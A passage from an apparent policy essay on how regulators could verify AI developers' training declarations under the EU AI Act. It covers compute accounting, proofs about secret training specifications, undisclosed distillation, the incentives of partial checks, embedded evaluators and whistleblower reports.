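which leaves 0.15 · 10^25 of the declared total for reinforcement learning. If the developer had declared only 8 · 10^24 operations, to stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, the declaration would contradict itself. A developer that wanted to lie consistently would also have to understate the amount of data or the size of the model, and the regulator can read the size from the weights.

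The regulator can then compare the declared amount of computation with the chips used. If H100s average 40% of their top speed during training, the declared run takes about 11 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for 23 days. Invoices, power records and staff can confirm that the developer used roughly that many chip-hours.

But if the chips actually averaged 50%, they performed 2 · 10^25 operations in the same time. The difference of 4 · 10^24 is more than twice the computation declared for the whole reinforcement-learning stage. Signed counters on the chips or taps on the network would reduce this uncertainty, once versions exist that the developer cannot manipulate.

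Reinforcement learning is especially hard to measure from outside because much of its computation goes into generating answers, which produces chip and power readings much like those from serving customers. A developer could declare some of it as customer traffic. To rule this out, the regulator would need records of the company's customer traffic as well as of its training.

### Proofs about a secret design

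Developers may agree to a check only if their designs stay secret. Peigné and colleagues propose that the developer publish a hash of its training specification and prove that the run followed the specification and stayed within a stated limit. The developer could prove, for example, that the sample run took fewer than 2 · 10^25 operations. The regulator would learn that the run complied with the limit, but not how many layers the model has or whether they are recurrent.

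In principle, a proof could also cover such features. A specification lists each operation and its inputs, so a rule against recurrence could require that no layer use its own earlier output or a later layer's output. A program could check every operation against this rule, and the developer could prove the program's result without revealing the list.

However, the regulator has to write the rule before it sees the design. If the model has a new kind of memory that the rule's wording doesn't cover, the proof will still be valid, though an engineer who read the specification might have noticed the new memory. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few independent experts read the specification in confidence and check that its hash matches the one in the proofs. The Commission's regulation already requires the experts it appoints to protect secret information.

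### What a truthful record can leave out

Even if every line of the sample declaration is true, other models and other training may have shaped the result.

Developers do much of the training design before the recorded run. They train small trial models to choose the data mixture and settings, and use other models to decide which web pages to keep. None of these models contributes an update to the final weights. A record of the final run can show which pages the developer kept, but not whether the filter removed all criticism of the developer.

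The training record may not reveal distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. If the new model learns to match the older model's probabilities for each token, the loss function contains those probabilities and a replay of the training reveals them. If it learns from text that the older model wrote, the objective is ordinary next-token prediction and the text looks like any other training file. *Annex XI* requires the developer to disclose how it obtained its data, so hiding the older model's role could break the law.

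A cooperative developer could supply evidence that a particular model generated the training text, such as attestation reports or proofs of inference. The regulator would then have to ask how that model was made, and ask the same about any model that generated its training text. If the text came from a competitor's service, the developer couldn't supply the competitor's training record.

Training may also continue after the record ends. Comparing the released weights with the last checkpoint would reveal this, but companies update their models often, and each new version would need a record that begins where the previous record ended. Some developers average the weights of several runs. They would have to submit a record for every run, and the verifier would also have to check the averaging.

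Developers could cover these cases by adding lines to the declaration about the models that filtered or wrote the data, earlier versions and later changes. Leaving something out would then at least be a false statement, for which the Commission can impose a fine. The verifier would not gain a technical way to find the omission.

### The case for using partial checks now

The main argument for starting with imperfect checks is that they change a company's incentives. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, so the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. If it sees a 5% chance of getting caught in a lie, the expected fine is at most €75 million, and a lie worth €100 million would be profitable. At a 20% chance, the expected fine rises to as much as €300 million. The calculation leaves out reputational damage and the possible withdrawal of the company's model, which both strengthen the deterrent.

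Partial checks also find honest mistakes, such as the mislabelled Pythia model that Kuditipudi and colleagues discovered. Some evidence can't be created later. If a regulator obtains hashes of a company's data, settings and checkpoints in 2027, it can decide how to use them in 2030, when the methods may be much better.

The argument against partial checks is that they can create more confidence than they deserve. A regulator might confirm the architecture, starting weights and objective in the sample declaration and announce that it has "verified" the model. The public would probably assume that this covered the data and the reinforcement learning too. Liu similarly objects to the word "auditability" because it suggests a single grade, when a system can pass one kind of check and fail another.

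A company that knows which lines the regulator checks can also move its violations to lines that go unchecked. If replay covers only the initial training, for instance, a developer could add forbidden data during reinforcement learning. The regulator might meanwhile send fewer inspectors because it relies on the technical result. This is more concerning because the tools are immature. Ansari places cryptographic proof-of-training among the least mature of the mechanisms that treaties would need.

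Both arguments have merit. False assurance comes mainly from certificates, and it is too early for a certificate that covers a whole model. The requirement to preserve evidence creates much less of this risk, because sealing a hash does not certify that a declaration is true. Hashing takes little compute, but storing a frontier model's checkpoints for up to ten years is expensive. When a regulator publishes a result, it could avoid most of the confusion by stating which line it checked, what share of the steps it replayed and whom it had to trust.

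### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People can often fill the gaps in a training record. An engineer may know that another company's model generated the synthetic text, or that the recorded run was the second attempt, and invoices and internal messages may show the same. Employees can also explain why the developer chose a particular reward, which replaying the training run cannot show.

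The Commission's regulation provides for employee-level access to models, but it doesn't mention interviews. The AI Office is considering a more extensive arrangement called embedded evaluations, in which outside experts spend an extended period with employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a workshop on these evaluations in January 2027.

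The access under discussion is meant for assessing systemic risks, but it could also be used to check a declaration. It includes training data and advance notice of new training methods. The European Commission still wants advice on how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and when a company may redact their findings. An evaluator who must leave out the most sensitive findings would be of limited use to the public but might still help the regulator.

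The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions along with a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Whistleblowers can report training that doesn't appear in the official record. They can also be mistaken or know only part of what happened, so the regulator needs a way to test their claims.

A sealed training record lets a verifier check an employee's report that the developer secretly altered a run. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps lasted 25 days, and the developer altered ten of those steps. The verifier would have to replay about 26,000 randomly chosen steps to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If an employee reports that the changes were made on a particular day, the verifier can replay all 4,000 steps from that day instead. The replay will find the altered steps if the report is right, and if every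 step matches, the developer can show that the accusation was wrong.

Tips and records work less well together when the hidden training happened outside the recorded run, because the inspector has no record of it to replay. The inspector would instead look for the other run's weights, data and chip-hours.
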